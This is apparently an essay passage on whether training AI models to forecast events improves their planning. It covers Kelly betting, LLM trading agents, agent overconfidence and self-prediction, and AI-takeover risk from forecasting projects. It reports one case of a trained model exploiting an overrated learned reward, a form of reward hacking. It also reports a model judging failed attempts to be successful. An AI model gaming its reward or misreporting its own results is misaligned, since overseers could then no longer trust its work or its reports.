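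One ScienceWorld task shows what the agent gained. It had to select a non-living thing and then move it into a box. The game lets the agent select the air without signaling a mistake, but air can't be moved into the box. The critic estimated the agent's chance of success at 3 to 34% after it selected the air and 54 to 80% after it went to look in the hallway. In actual trials continued from those points, the agent failed all 24 after selecting the air and succeeded in 19 of 24 after going to the hallway.

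### Predictions that go bad when an agent relies on them

A predictor that ranks an agent's options well at first can get worse at it as the agent learns from it, because the agent starts to propose different options. In a variant where Gao and colleagues stopped retraining the world model after the start, success on ScienceWorld was 38.7%, no better than with the standard method, although they ran this variant only once.

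Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, faced a more extreme version of the same problem. They wanted to train a model with 27 billion parameters to suggest changes to how other language models learn, such as a different optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's numbers during training). Properly testing a suggestion requires training a whole model, which can take about 45 hours on a powerful chip. They estimated that testing every suggestion made during reinforcement learning would cost over 16 million dollars. So they had another model, GPT-6 Sol, read the records of 100 real experiments and predict how much each suggestion would help, and they used its predictions as the reward.

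When the records stayed the same throughout training, the predictions got steadily worse. GPT-6 Sol picked the better of two suggestions 72% of the time early in training but only 37% of the time by the end, which is worse than chance. Training had taught the other model to make the kinds of suggestion that GPT-6 Sol overrated, a form of the optimizer's curse. For example, GPT-6 Sol wrongly expected a certain change of optimizer to help one family of models. As the other model trained, the share of its suggestions for that family that proposed changing how those models are trained rose from 30% to 79%.

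Lin and colleagues largely fixed this by pausing now and then to run real experiments on the suggestions GPT-6 Sol rated highest, and adding the results to its records. The model then stayed right 61 to 69% of the time. Testing the highest-rated suggestions worked much better than testing random ones, because training was about to reinforce the highest-rated ones. Training an event forecaster doesn't provide this correction, because its questions don't concentrate on the options an agent is likely to choose.

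On new test tasks, the trained model's suggestions reduced the error of ordinary language models by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. Before training, the same model's suggestions increased the error by 7.9 thousandths. GPT-6 Sol's own suggestions reduced it by 6.5 thousandths, or by 6.2 when it could first read 300 experimental records. GPT-6 Sol could judge ideas well enough to train the smaller model but was worse than that model at coming up with them, so proposing good options is at least partly a separate skill from predicting how they will turn out.

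### How an accurate forecaster can lose money

Prediction markets offer the cleanest test of whether good event forecasts lead to good decisions. A small bettor has almost no effect on an election, so the problem with restart records doesn't arise, and the bettor can act directly on the forecast of the event. The bettor only has to decide how to use the probability.

Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if an event happens, and the true chance is 60%. Someone who knows this should buy, but how much? In 1956, John Kelly worked out the stake that makes a bettor's money grow fastest over many bets. With a believed chance $p$ and a price $q$, the fraction of one's money to stake is

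$$f = \frac{p-q}{1-q}.$$

Here that gives $(0.6-0.5)/0.5 = 20\%$. Each win then multiplies the money by 1.2, and each loss multiplies it by 0.8. With 60 wins and 40 losses in 100 bets, the money grows by about 2% per bet on average.

If the bettor instead believes the chance is 70%, she still picks the right side, but the formula gives a stake of 40% of her money. Each win multiplies her money by 1.4 and each loss multiplies it by 0.6, and over many bets it slowly shrinks. The table shows what 1,000 dollars becomes after 60 wins and 40 losses for people with different beliefs about the same bet.

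| Believed chance (true chance 60%) | Share of money staked | Typical growth per bet | 1,000 dollars after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | +1.5% | 4,500 |
| 60% | 20% | +2.0% | 7,490 |
| 65% | 30% | +1.5% | 4,370 |
| 70% | 40% | −0.2% | 783 |
| 75% | 50% | −3.3% | 33 |

Being 5 points off in either direction costs about the same. For larger errors, overconfidence is far worse than caution, because someone who believes 50% doesn't bet and keeps her 1,000 dollars.

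The Brier score doesn't register this. The forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of $0.6 \times 0.09 + 0.4 \times 0.49 = 0.25$, exactly the same as the market's 50%. She is as accurate as the market, and she loses money to it. *KellyBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark for making decisions over a long series of bets, describes the general condition: a Kelly bettor's money grows if her probabilities are closer to the truth than those implied by the odds. The distance here is the one that statisticians call relative entropy, written $D$, which punishes overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. The growth rate is

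$$D(\text{truth}, \text{odds}) - D(\text{truth}, \text{belief}) = 0.0201 - 0.0226 \approx -0.002.$$

Professional gamblers protect themselves by staking only part of what the formula recommends. If the forecaster who believes the probability is 70% stakes a quarter of the recommended amount, or 10% of her money, she gains about 1.5% per bet despite the same mistaken belief.

A different rule can turn any accuracy advantage over the market into profit. Suppose she buys $p-q$ shares when she thinks the event is underpriced, and $q-p$ shares of the opposite outcome when she thinks it is overpriced. With the outcome $z$ coded 1 or 0, her profit on each question before fees is

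$$(p-q)(z-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(q-z)^2 - (p-z)^2 + (p-q)^2\right].$$

The first two terms are the market's Brier score minus her own, and the last term can't be negative. So if she has a better average Brier score than the market over many questions, she makes money. She can profit even with a worse score than the market's if she disagrees with it by enough. The forecaster who says 70% buys 0.2 shares and earns 2 cents on average, although she would slowly go broke if she bet by the Kelly formula.

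*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) develops this idea into a general theory. Some forecasters beat prediction markets on accuracy and still lose money, but the paper shows that accuracy and expected profit go together under what it calls a "proper" betting rule. On thousands of stored AI forecasts, this was the only rule that reliably turned accuracy into returns. In a live trial, an agent using Gemini 3 traded in 129 markets on the exchange Kalshi over 26 days and earned 24.2%, excluding extreme results. The theory covers average profit but not the risk of large losses.

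### Forecasting agents that trade

In their simulated bets, Turtel and colleagues had their trained model buy one share on each of the 1,265 test questions, plus one cent per share to simulate fees. The model made $52 on $433 of bets, although its average Brier score was worse than the market's. OpenAI's o1 made $39. Almost all of the trained model's profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%, where its win rate was 11.8 percentage points higher than the prices implied. Betting against the market gained nothing when prices were close to 0% or 100%.

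These bets show that a forecaster's predictions can contain information that market prices don't, even if they are less accurate overall. They don't show that the forecaster could have made much real money. Even the untrained model made a profit, so some prices may have been out of date. The rule also bought one share every time, so the model had no decisions to make and couldn't bet too much.

In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated what five betting rules would have earned from the forecasts an agent had made while trading on Polymarket. The forecasts, prices and times were the same for every rule, so the rules differed only in the choice and size of bets.

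| Betting rule | Bets | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars on every contract the agent thought too cheap | 58 | −10.7% |
| The same bets, with stakes proportional to the disagreement with the market | 58 | −55.5% |
| 10 dollars, only if the disagreement exceeded 5 points | 48 | −9.3% |
| 10 dollars, after further checks, such as on the agent's confidence and the age of its data | 42 | −4.7% |
| The same 42 bets, with a quarter of the Kelly stake | 42 | +15.9% |

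The forecasts were poor, with an average Brier score of 0.329, which is worse than saying 50% every time. Betting in proportion to the disagreement did very badly because it put the most money where the agent was furthest from the market, and those were often the forecasts it had got most wrong. A Kelly stake also grows with the disagreement, but for the same disagreement it is smaller on long shots. For a 10-point disagreement, a quarter of the Kelly stake is 12.5% of one's money if the contract costs 80 cents, and 2.8% if it costs 10 cents.

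Full Kelly stakes would have been reckless with forecasts like these. In one case, the market price implied a 35% chance that oil would stay below 100 dollars until the end of the month. The agent's forecast was 82%, so the formula recommended staking 72.5% of its money on that one bet. The profit from the best rule is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues estimate that it could plausibly have been anywhere from 4% to 30%, but the real range is wider because several of their markets depended on related events. On a larger set of 132 bets of 10 dollars each, the agent made 5.9%, and the plausible range for that figure includes a loss.

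Language models that make all of these decisions themselves have mostly lost money. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days. They told the models to estimate the true probability, calculate the expected profit and size the bet to match, and they limited any one market to 15% of the account. All six models lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. Gemini 3 Pro lost 30.5%, whereas the fixed betting rule in the trial above made a profit, though the markets and dates differed.

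Frequent trading was probably part of the problem. The models made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes, and buying a contract often costs 2 to 5 cents more than selling it brings in. A model that buys at 50 cents and can only sell at 48 immediately loses 4% of its stake. But one of the worst performers made the fewest trades, so trading costs can't explain everything. Zhang and colleagues found that models whose first bet in each market was right more often tended to finish with more money, while the amount of research made no clear difference. This is some evidence that better forecasts lead to better results, though it comes from only six models.

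The same models lost an average of 1.1% in a month on Polymarket, where they could choose their own markets, compared with 22.6% on Kalshi over the same period. One model lost nothing because it never placed a bet. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets and still lost 1.9%, while GLM-4.7 won only 10.5% and lost 0.1%. Contracts bought for 80 cents have to pay out four times in five to break even, so a bettor's win rate means little without the prices it paid.

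Results in stock trading are similar. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reports that no run by a language-model agent earned a significant return beyond what its exposure to the market explained, and that a simple rule that followed price trends earned more than every agent. The agents picked the right kind of news but acted too late to profit. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, remembered what had happened in 2022 but didn't profit from it when trading through that year, even though hindsight about real events should be more useful than any forecast.

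### Deciding whether a forecast is worth buying

Gathering information usually takes time or money, so an agent has to judge when to stop. The value of more information depends on what the agent could do with it. Suppose the engineer has time for one repair. A restart works 60% of the time, and undoing the software release works 50% of the time, whether or not a restart would have worked. A diagnostic test would show for certain whether a restart will work. Without the test, she restarts the service and has a 60% chance of success. With it, she restarts only if that will work and otherwise undoes the release, which raises her chance to $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 80\%$. If failure costs 1,000 dollars, the test is worth up to 200 dollars. But if undoing the release works only 5% of the time, her chance with the test is 62% and the test is worth only 20 dollars, because she has no good alternative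 when a restart won't work.

*Forecast Workflow Bench* (Nagashima, 2026) tested this skill directly in 1,251 cases where an agent had to reserve enough capacity for a day of electricity demand or bicycle hire. The penalty for reserving too little was larger than for reserving too much. The agent could plan from past demand for free or pay for a forecast from one of three specialised models, and a separate program turned the chosen forecast into a plan. The agent's score combined the penalty for its mistakes with the share of its budget it spent, and lower scores were better.

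GPT-6 Astra did best, with a score of 0.40 (lower is better). It bought only the cheapest kind of forecast, and only in some cases, spending 2.5% of its budget. Buying the most expensive forecast every time led to plans that were about as good, but scored 0.87 because of the cost. The best free rule scored 0.51. In a small comparison, Nagashima told GPT-6 Astra to ignore the price of forecasts. It then spent about 65 times as much and made only slightly better plans, so it was adjusting its purchases to the goal it was given rather than always spending little.

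The smaller models that Nagashima ran locally did not do significantly better when they could buy forecasts, and two did significantly worse. One spent 91% of its budget on forecasts that ended before the day in question, then submitted a free plan anyway. All the smaller models scored worse than the free rule. On 100 repeated cases, GPT-6 Astra came first again, but its small lead over the best fixed rule could have been due to chance. The forecasts were equally accurate for every agent, so the large differences in results came from how the agents used them.

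### What a forecasting reward leaves untrained

Practice on event questions could still improve an agent's choices by improving its calibration. In the Kelly example, the two bettors differ only in their probability estimates. The one who estimates 60% multiplies her money, and the one who estimates 70% loses it. If forecasting practice makes an agent less overconfident, the agent should commit too much money or time less often.

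But an agent can't decide how much to commit from calibrated forecasts alone. The Brier score penalizes a 10-point error equally whether it would lead to a small loss or to ruin. Training for accuracy can even make decisions worse. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Jang, Kim and Zhang, who rewarded an agent only for predicting the market correctly. Its accuracy improved while its trading returns fell, and the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

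Event questions also come with the options already written, except for open-ended ones, which make a model think of possible answers, such as who might become prime minister, but not of possible actions. The engineer would get no practice at thinking of a repair that nobody had suggested. If all the options are poor, a planner will choose a poor one even if it compares them perfectly.

Forecasting with search tools comes closest to teaching an agent when to look for more information. The model trained on share prices, for example, learned to search more on hard questions than on easy ones. But the usual Brier reward doesn't penalise extra searches. A developer could add a penalty for each search, or let the model choose its own bets and reward it for how much its money grows. These changes would train more of the missing skills, but the model would then be practising decisions as well as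 forecasts.

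## Can agents predict whether they will succeed?

An agent that plans has to predict its own conduct as well as the world's response to it. When the engineer tells her manager that the payment service will be healthy by six o'clock, she is partly predicting that she will type the commands correctly, notice when a repair isn't working, and give up on it soon enough to try another. Her plan to try her own repair and then phone the supplier at four is good only if she will really stop at four.

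Language models are bad at it, and their errors go mostly one way. They expect to succeed far more often than they do.

### Estimates before, during and after a task

The most direct measurement comes from Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They had three models attempt 100 hard programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A second copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance that the attempt would succeed. It gave estimates before the work began, at three points during the work, and after it was finished. In another version, the researchers told the estimator to look for bugs in the finished work before giving its estimate.

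| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every Brier score in the study was worse than the 0.25 that a model would get by always answering 50%. The models were also more prone to overconfidence than underconfidence. On tasks they failed, 62% of their estimated chances of success were 70% or higher, while on tasks they solved, only 11% were below 30%.

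Estimates that are too high on average can still be useful if they are higher for the tasks the agent will solve. A statistic called AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 50%. The estimates made beforehand scored 62% for GPT, 64% for Claude and 53% for Gemini. Estimates made after reading the finished work scored 58%, 55% and 51%, even though the estimator had more information. With only 100 tasks, each of these differences could be due to chance, but the earlier estimates scored higher for all three models.

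Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking work reassures a reviewer. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the estimator put the chance of success at 45%, because the solution depended on an exact internal name that was hard to know without looking it up. After reading a tidy piece of code, it estimated 82%, but the code failed.

Estimates made partway through were no better overall. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its true success rate. Its confidence fell at least as much on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed, so the drop didn't help decide which attempts to stop. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar problem in long research tasks, where agents often abandon one line of search for another, so their confidence midway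 is a poor guide to the outcome.

All three models were best calibrated when told to look for bugs. One failed change added a single line to make a search return an extra field. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success, while a reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25% after noticing that a later step would drop the field. But for GPT, the instruction lowered estimates by about 11 points on successes and failures alike, and a simple statistical correction to the ordinary estimates worked much better than the instruction. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell further on failures than on successes, which suggests that the reviewers found real bugs, but neither difference was statistically significant.

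### What overconfidence costs

Suppose success is worth 1 and failure costs 0.5. If the chance of success is $p$, an attempt is worth

$$p - 0.5\,(1-p) = 1.5p - 0.5$$

on average, which is positive only if $p$ is above one third. An agent that succeeds 22% of the time loses 0.17 per attempt. If it believes its chance is 77%, it expects to gain 0.66, so it will keep accepting tasks that it should turn down.

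Over 100 such tasks, the agent gains 22 and loses 39, a total of −17. If it knew only that it succeeds 22% of the time, it would decline every task and finish at zero. If it also knew which 22 tasks it would solve, it would attempt only those and finish at +22. Better calibration is therefore enough to avoid a loss, but a positive total requires the agent to distinguish the tasks it will solve from those it won't. When the penalty for failure is small, overconfidence does no harm. At a penalty of 0.2, for example, even a 22% chance of success is worth taking.

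Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran an experiment much like this example. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could fulfil about half, so accepting all or none would earn nothing on average. The models saw the results of their earlier contracts before deciding on the next.

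The models' choices were reasonably consistent with their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high and stayed above 50% even after a run of failures. Some models still learned to be more careful. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It had not become better at telling good contracts from bad ones, but slightly lower confidence let it use what ability it already had. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate and earned roughly nothing.

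### How newer models compare

The models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked newer models to estimate their chances of success on command-line tasks before starting. Estimates from GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with openly available weights, were 13 percentage points too high on one set of tasks and 15 points too high on a harder set. Estimates from two 9-billion-parameter models were 22 to 41 points too high.

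The gap for GLM-5.2 is much smaller than the 34 to 55 points that Kaddour and colleagues measured after the work was finished, but the tasks were easier for it. GLM-5.2 solved 73% of the first set, so its estimate could be at most 27 points too high. Some of the apparent improvement in predicting success may just come from solving more of the tasks. As the tasks got harder, all the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell.

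In one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and the small model Qwen3.5-9B in none, yet both had predicted an 88% chance of success. In another of the harder tasks, Qwen3.5-9B predicted only an 18% chance, which was sensible, since it succeeded in one of 32 attempts. But when it reviewed those attempts afterward, it judged 31 of them successful.

Leading commercial models differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) audits agents, built on six companies' models, that answer questions by searching through evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol typically stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the ordinary version of the test and slightly overconfident when the evidence was harder to find. Across all six companies' models,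 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence above 80%.

Models are often too pessimistic about how long they will take, however. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them on the same tasks in separate runs. GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated its time on 83% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra on 66% and Fable 5.1 on 63%. Their estimates were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested other models and found that their estimates were four to seven times too long. These models often predicted minutes for tasks that took seconds.

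This is probably because models are trained on much more text about how long such work takes people than about how long it takes models. That matters for improving their success estimates, because what a model has learned about how a task usually goes may be true of people but not of models.

### The planning fallacy and the outside view

People make the opposite error about time and underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a bias psychologists call the planning fallacy. They also overestimate how generously they will behave and how often they will carry out their intentions. According to research summarised in *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), people make these errors because they imagine how their plan will unfold and ignore how similar plans turned out, even when they remember that those plans failed.

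Other people tend to predict someone's results better than that person does. Observers who learned about someone else's task predicted a later finish than the person did and relied more on past experience. Students predicting a classmate's exam result were less optimistic and more accurate than the classmate, because they gave more weight to earlier results than to hopes. Psychologists call the person's way of thinking the inside view and the observer's the outside view, which means treating a case as one of many similar cases and asking how those usually end.

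Reference-class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. The engineer could use it for her six o'clock promise:

1. Choose a group of similar past cases, such as her last 20 payment outages that began around noon.
2. Find out how they ended. If she had fixed nine of them by six, her starting estimate is 45%.
3. Adjust for what is different this time, but only by as much as the evidence justifies. If she already knows what caused the fault, she might go up to 55%.

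Taking the inside view, she might have estimated 85%, because each step of her plan looks easy. Event forecasters routinely start from the base rate. To predict whether a minister will survive a scandal, they first look at how often ministers do. A model that has practised on thousands of event questions may well have picked up this habit, which is the one an overconfident agent most needs.

Skilled forecasters are not always as good at predicting what individuals will do, though. Chen and colleagues studied 6,150 questions on the prediction market Manifold in which users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a draft by Friday. Other users then traded on the answers with play money. The final prices implied that the outcomes would happen 49.4% of the time, but they happened 45.0% of the time. Prices on questions about other events were only 0.9 points too high.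 Among personal questions with final prices between 20% and 80%, prices were 9.4 points too high.

Most markets opened at 50%, so the error came from the trading. On the first day, traders lowered the prices of outside events by 4.5 points on average, towards the rate at which such events happen. They lowered the prices of personal goals by only 0.8 points, although people reached fewer than half of them. On questions about something the person would not want, such as a relapse, traders lowered the price by 6.4 points. They may have shared the person's hopes or had only the stated goal to go on, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Traders who had dealt with the person before picked the winning side no more often than strangers did.

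The crowd was therefore good at forecasting world events and worse at forecasting whether a particular person would succeed. But traders who bought in both kinds of market earned about as much per share in each, so the study doesn't show that the same people forecast worse when the question is about a person. An error of 4.4 points is also much smaller than the 55-point gap for an agent that expects to succeed 77% of the time and succeeds 22% of the time.

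The personal markets were less accurate than markets on outside events, with an average Brier score of 0.105 compared with 0.049, mostly because their prices did a worse job of separating the goals people would reach from those they wouldn't. Optimism was a smaller problem. When Chen and colleagues corrected later prices for the bias they had found in earlier ones, the score improved by only 1.5%, which could be chance. The person whose goal it was had much of the missing information, and their own trades supplied 38% of the movement towards the right answer, compared with 9% for the creators of outside questions. An agent might also have private information about itself, such as a plan that nobody else has seen.

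### Teaching an agent its own track record

The outside view can be very informative for an agent. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a predictor that used only fixed properties of each programming task, with no information about the agent's attempt. It ranked a success above a failure 84% of the time. The models in Kaddour and colleagues' study did so 51% to 64% of the time, though on a different and harder benchmark. A predictor based only on the task can help decide whether to attempt it or which model to give it to, but can't tell a good attempt from a bad one because it gives both the same estimate.

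The predictor learned from records of successful and failed runs. A language model starts without such records of itself, since much of what it has read describes the work of people and older models, but training can supply them. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on household chores in ALFWorld, using the Brier reward that other researchers use to train event forecasters. At every step, the agent wrote down its next action and its estimated chance of finishing the chore, as a percentage. After each attempt, the Brier reward scored each percentage against the result. The agent also earned a reward for finishing the chore.

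In four versions of this training, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always gave 5.7% as its confidence would have had almost no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.054. The trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054.

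They also learned which chores they tend to fail. In one check, the untrained agent estimated exactly a 50% chance of success at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, the agent's first estimate ranked a success above a failure 64% to 70% of the time, compared with 56% before. It still could not tell which of several attempts at the same chore would work. In a second game, TextWorld, that ability improved in the first few steps, then faded.

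The agent completed about 20% of the ALFWorld chores both before and after training, so more accurate success estimates did not by themselves improve its performance. The estimates would still be useful for deciding, for example, which chores to give to a stronger model. Hathidara trained each of the four versions only once, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

### Forecasting what a model will do

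Estimating success is one case of a more general skill, predicting a model's behaviour. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained models to do this directly. The forecaster reads a question, a model's reasoning and its answer, then predicts how often the model would give the same answer again, or how the answer would change if part of the question were missing. To get the training targets, the researchers ran the model ten times on each question and ten times on each shortened version.

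For one small model, Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster's predictions of repeated answers had a rank correlation of 0.74 with what happened. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, given the same reasoning, reached 0.22 and 0.27. On the missing-part task, the forecaster reached 0.65, GPT-5.4 0.42 and Claude 0.52. The two large models are far better at reading in general, but they had not been trained on how this model's reasoning relates to its answers.

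Without training, a model had no advantage in predicting its own behaviour. When Levy and colleagues had a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, read its own reasoning and make the predictions, it did much worse than the trained forecaster and also worse than GPT-5.4 and Claude. Yet the trained forecaster worked best when it started as a copy of OLMo. The model's internal workings seem to contain useful information about its behaviour, but the model can't use it without training on its own results.

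The training did not carry over easily to new subjects. When a forecaster trained on two sets of questions was tested on a third, its predictions of repeated answers had correlations of only 0.005 to 0.24. After up to about 600 more training steps on the new set, the correlations rose to between 0.19 and 0.54. The study also measured consistency, which differs from success because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

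An agent that makes explicit plans is easier to predict. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained several game-playing agents on the puzzle Sokoban and tried to predict their next five moves. A predictor given only MuZero's current position and move got all five right 40% of the time, compared with 87% for a predictor that was also given MuZero's plan.

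For agents that don't write plans, Chung and colleagues ran a copy of the agent inside a learned world model to predict what it would do. This worked better than reading MuZero's plans, as long as the world model was accurate. When the researchers deliberately made the world models worse, predictions based on simulation usually lost more accuracy than those based on plans, because an agent facing a distorted position behaves strangely. But with the worse models, even informative plans didn't reliably predict events, such as whether the agent would reach a certain square.

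Similarly, the engineer's plan is a good guide to what she will do next, but whether it will work also depends on how the payment service responds.

### Would practice on outside events correct these estimates?

Training on forecasting could plausibly correct part of agents' general tendency to overestimate their chances of success. Some of that overconfidence seems to have little to do with the task. GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all its answers above 90%, and Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before starting averaged 99%. A Brier reward penalises unwarranted certainty on any subject. OpenForecaster's improved calibration on question-answering benchmarks is also encouraging, because a model's confidence in an answer is an estimate of its own success. The contract experiment suggests that a small drop in confidence can lead to much better decisions.

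But event questions don't show how far a particular agent should lower its estimates of success. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates after a task were 55 points too high, while GLM-5.2's estimates before a task were about 13 points too high. The right correction also changes whenever the agent improves or moves to harder work. A model that learned to be doubtful by forecasting news events could become too cautious about tasks it nearly always completes.

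There is less reason to expect practice at forecasting events to help an agent predict which tasks it will solve. Trained predictors that do this well have learned from the results of agents' own work. Even Hathidara's agent, which trained on its own successes and failures, learned to recognise hard chores but not bad attempts. Forecasting practice might teach an agent to ask how similar attempts have gone, but the agent would still need a record of those attempts to find out.

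Training an agent to predict its own success is more direct than training it to forecast events, and it takes little extra work. An agent that learns by GRPO already makes several attempts at each task, and training already checks which ones succeed. A developer who wants better success estimates can have the agent state one for each attempt and score it against the result, without collecting any questions about the news.

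## Does possible transfer to planning count against building forecasting systems?

Suppose a charity wants to build an AI forecaster that governments and the public can consult. Someone who worries about powerful agents might object that the same training could produce better planners. The objection depends on four claims:

1. Training a model to forecast events makes it better at planning.
2. The improvement is large compared with what developers get by training agents directly.
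3. The charity's project adds to what developers would have done anyway.
4. Stronger planning raises risk by more than better forecasts reduce it.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, argue for building such tools. They expect good forecasts of new technologies and their strategic effects to help people prepare for dangers, and they think trusted forecasters with strong records could help rival parties agree on what to expect. Much of their argument is that AI is improving so fast that developing a helpful tool slightly sooner could make it available before the danger it addresses arrives. Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, makes a similar argument about policy advice. It is unclear whether AI will be able to analyse the problems it creates before it creates them, so he wants to speed up the analysis.

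### Which questions the model practises on

So far, practice on news questions has improved models' calibration on other subjects, but nobody has shown that it improves their choice of actions. In an online exchange about forecasting training, one participant worried that it might teach only calibration that doesn't carry over widely. Another suggested asking a wider range of questions, such as how a patient's illness will progress or whether a program will still pass its tests after a change. Developers could also make a model forecast the consequences whenever its decisions affect the outside world. The second participant noted that this would make models more capable, and expected AI companies to think of it on their own.

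This remedy for narrow training makes the objection stronger, because predicting whether a program will pass its tests after a change is predicting the result of an action. Qwen's agent improved at several kinds of work after practising such predictions, though perhaps not because the predictions were accurate. Levy writes in *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* that a strongly superhuman forecaster would let people make superhuman decisions by forecasting the results. If so, it could probably do the same for AI agents.

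The charity therefore has some control over the side effect. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that optimising for one measure can improve other abilities. They prefer measures with less of this spillover, but accept some if the target ability still gains more. By that standard, forecasting elections and inflation is better practice than predicting the results of commands.

### The comparison with training agents directly

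A developer who wants a better planner can train it on tasks that need planning. On ALFWorld's household chores, this worked far better than rewarding accurate predictions. Event forecasting is even less closely related to planning than those predictions are.

In its 2024 essay on AI for epistemics (AI that helps people work out what is true), the research organisation Forethought recommended leaving some work to industry, such as training agents to pursue longer tasks, because companies already have huge incentives to do it. It also warned about the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which exploit growing computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. A clever forecasting technique may therefore be worthless within a couple of years, along with any planning ability that came with it.

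The comparison is less reassuring for plans that take months. Forethought argues for advancing "understanding" ahead of "building" partly because technical work usually gives better feedback. A coding agent can run its program and see whether it works, but an agent trying to win a trade dispute can't practise on thousands of trade disputes. Old news offers thousands of political and commercial questions with known answers. If forecasting practice adds anything that direct training can't easily provide, it is likely to help with strategy. Strategic skill is also among the abilities that people who fear an AI takeover worry about most.

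### Whether it would happen anyway

Levy argues that the leading companies clearly aren't training models to forecast at scale. In Levy's tests, a few thousand dollars of forecasting practice improved a model more than two years of general progress had. That would leave a lot of room for a public project. But Thinking Machines and Mantic have already trained a forecaster, and Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* suggests that people are probably already willing to invest in forecasting. It adds that as AI takes over more research and development, anyone willing to spend enough on computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly.

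Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes how a project could end up making little difference. Commercial developers may fill the gap, the charity's work may displace work that the market would have paid for, or later AI may make the project easy to repeat. Forethought still sees value in a temporary lead if it comes at a crucial time, or if early progress speeds up later progress.

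If other developers soon overtake the charity's forecaster, they will probably overtake its contribution to planning too. The objection holds only if the harm outlasts the benefit, which could happen if the charity publishes its questions and training method. A larger company could then use them to train its strongest agents while the charity's forecaster went out of date. Forethought recommends automated question-writing because it scales with computing power, which would also make it attractive to a company training agents.

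Keeping the training data private would reduce this risk, but it would also make the forecaster harder to inspect, and Forethought wants outsiders to be able to audit such tools. A compromise is to restrict access to the training data but publish every forecast and its result, so that people can check the forecaster's record.

### Weighing faster planning against earlier forecasts

The *Appendices* address the worry that any useful application might speed up AI progress. Forethought thinks some applications, such as negotiation tools, are too far from core AI research to speed it up much. For applications with a larger effect, such as tools that automate research, it proposes weighing the benefit of having the application earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if advanced AI came later.

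Suppose the charity's project brings good forecasting forward by $f$ months and dangerous planners forward by $p$ months. If each month of earlier forecasting is worth $b$ and each month of earlier planners costs $c$, the project is worthwhile when

$$bf > cp.$$

If $f = 6$ and $p = 0.1$ (about three days), the project does more good than harm unless a month of earlier planners is more than 60 times as bad as a month of earlier forecasting is good. If the charity trains on the results of actions and $p$ rises to 2, the threshold falls to 3. Nobody has measured these quantities, and people disagree widely about $c$. But someone who thinks $p$ is tiny can justify stopping the project only if they think $c$ is very large.

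Forethought also prefers speeding up helpful applications to slowing down harmful ones, which it considers more cooperative and easier, because if one developer gives up a profitable technology, another will probably continue. That is a good reason not to rely on holding agents back, but it doesn't cancel the harm from a forecasting project that speeds agents up. The *Appendices* count any such effect as a downside.

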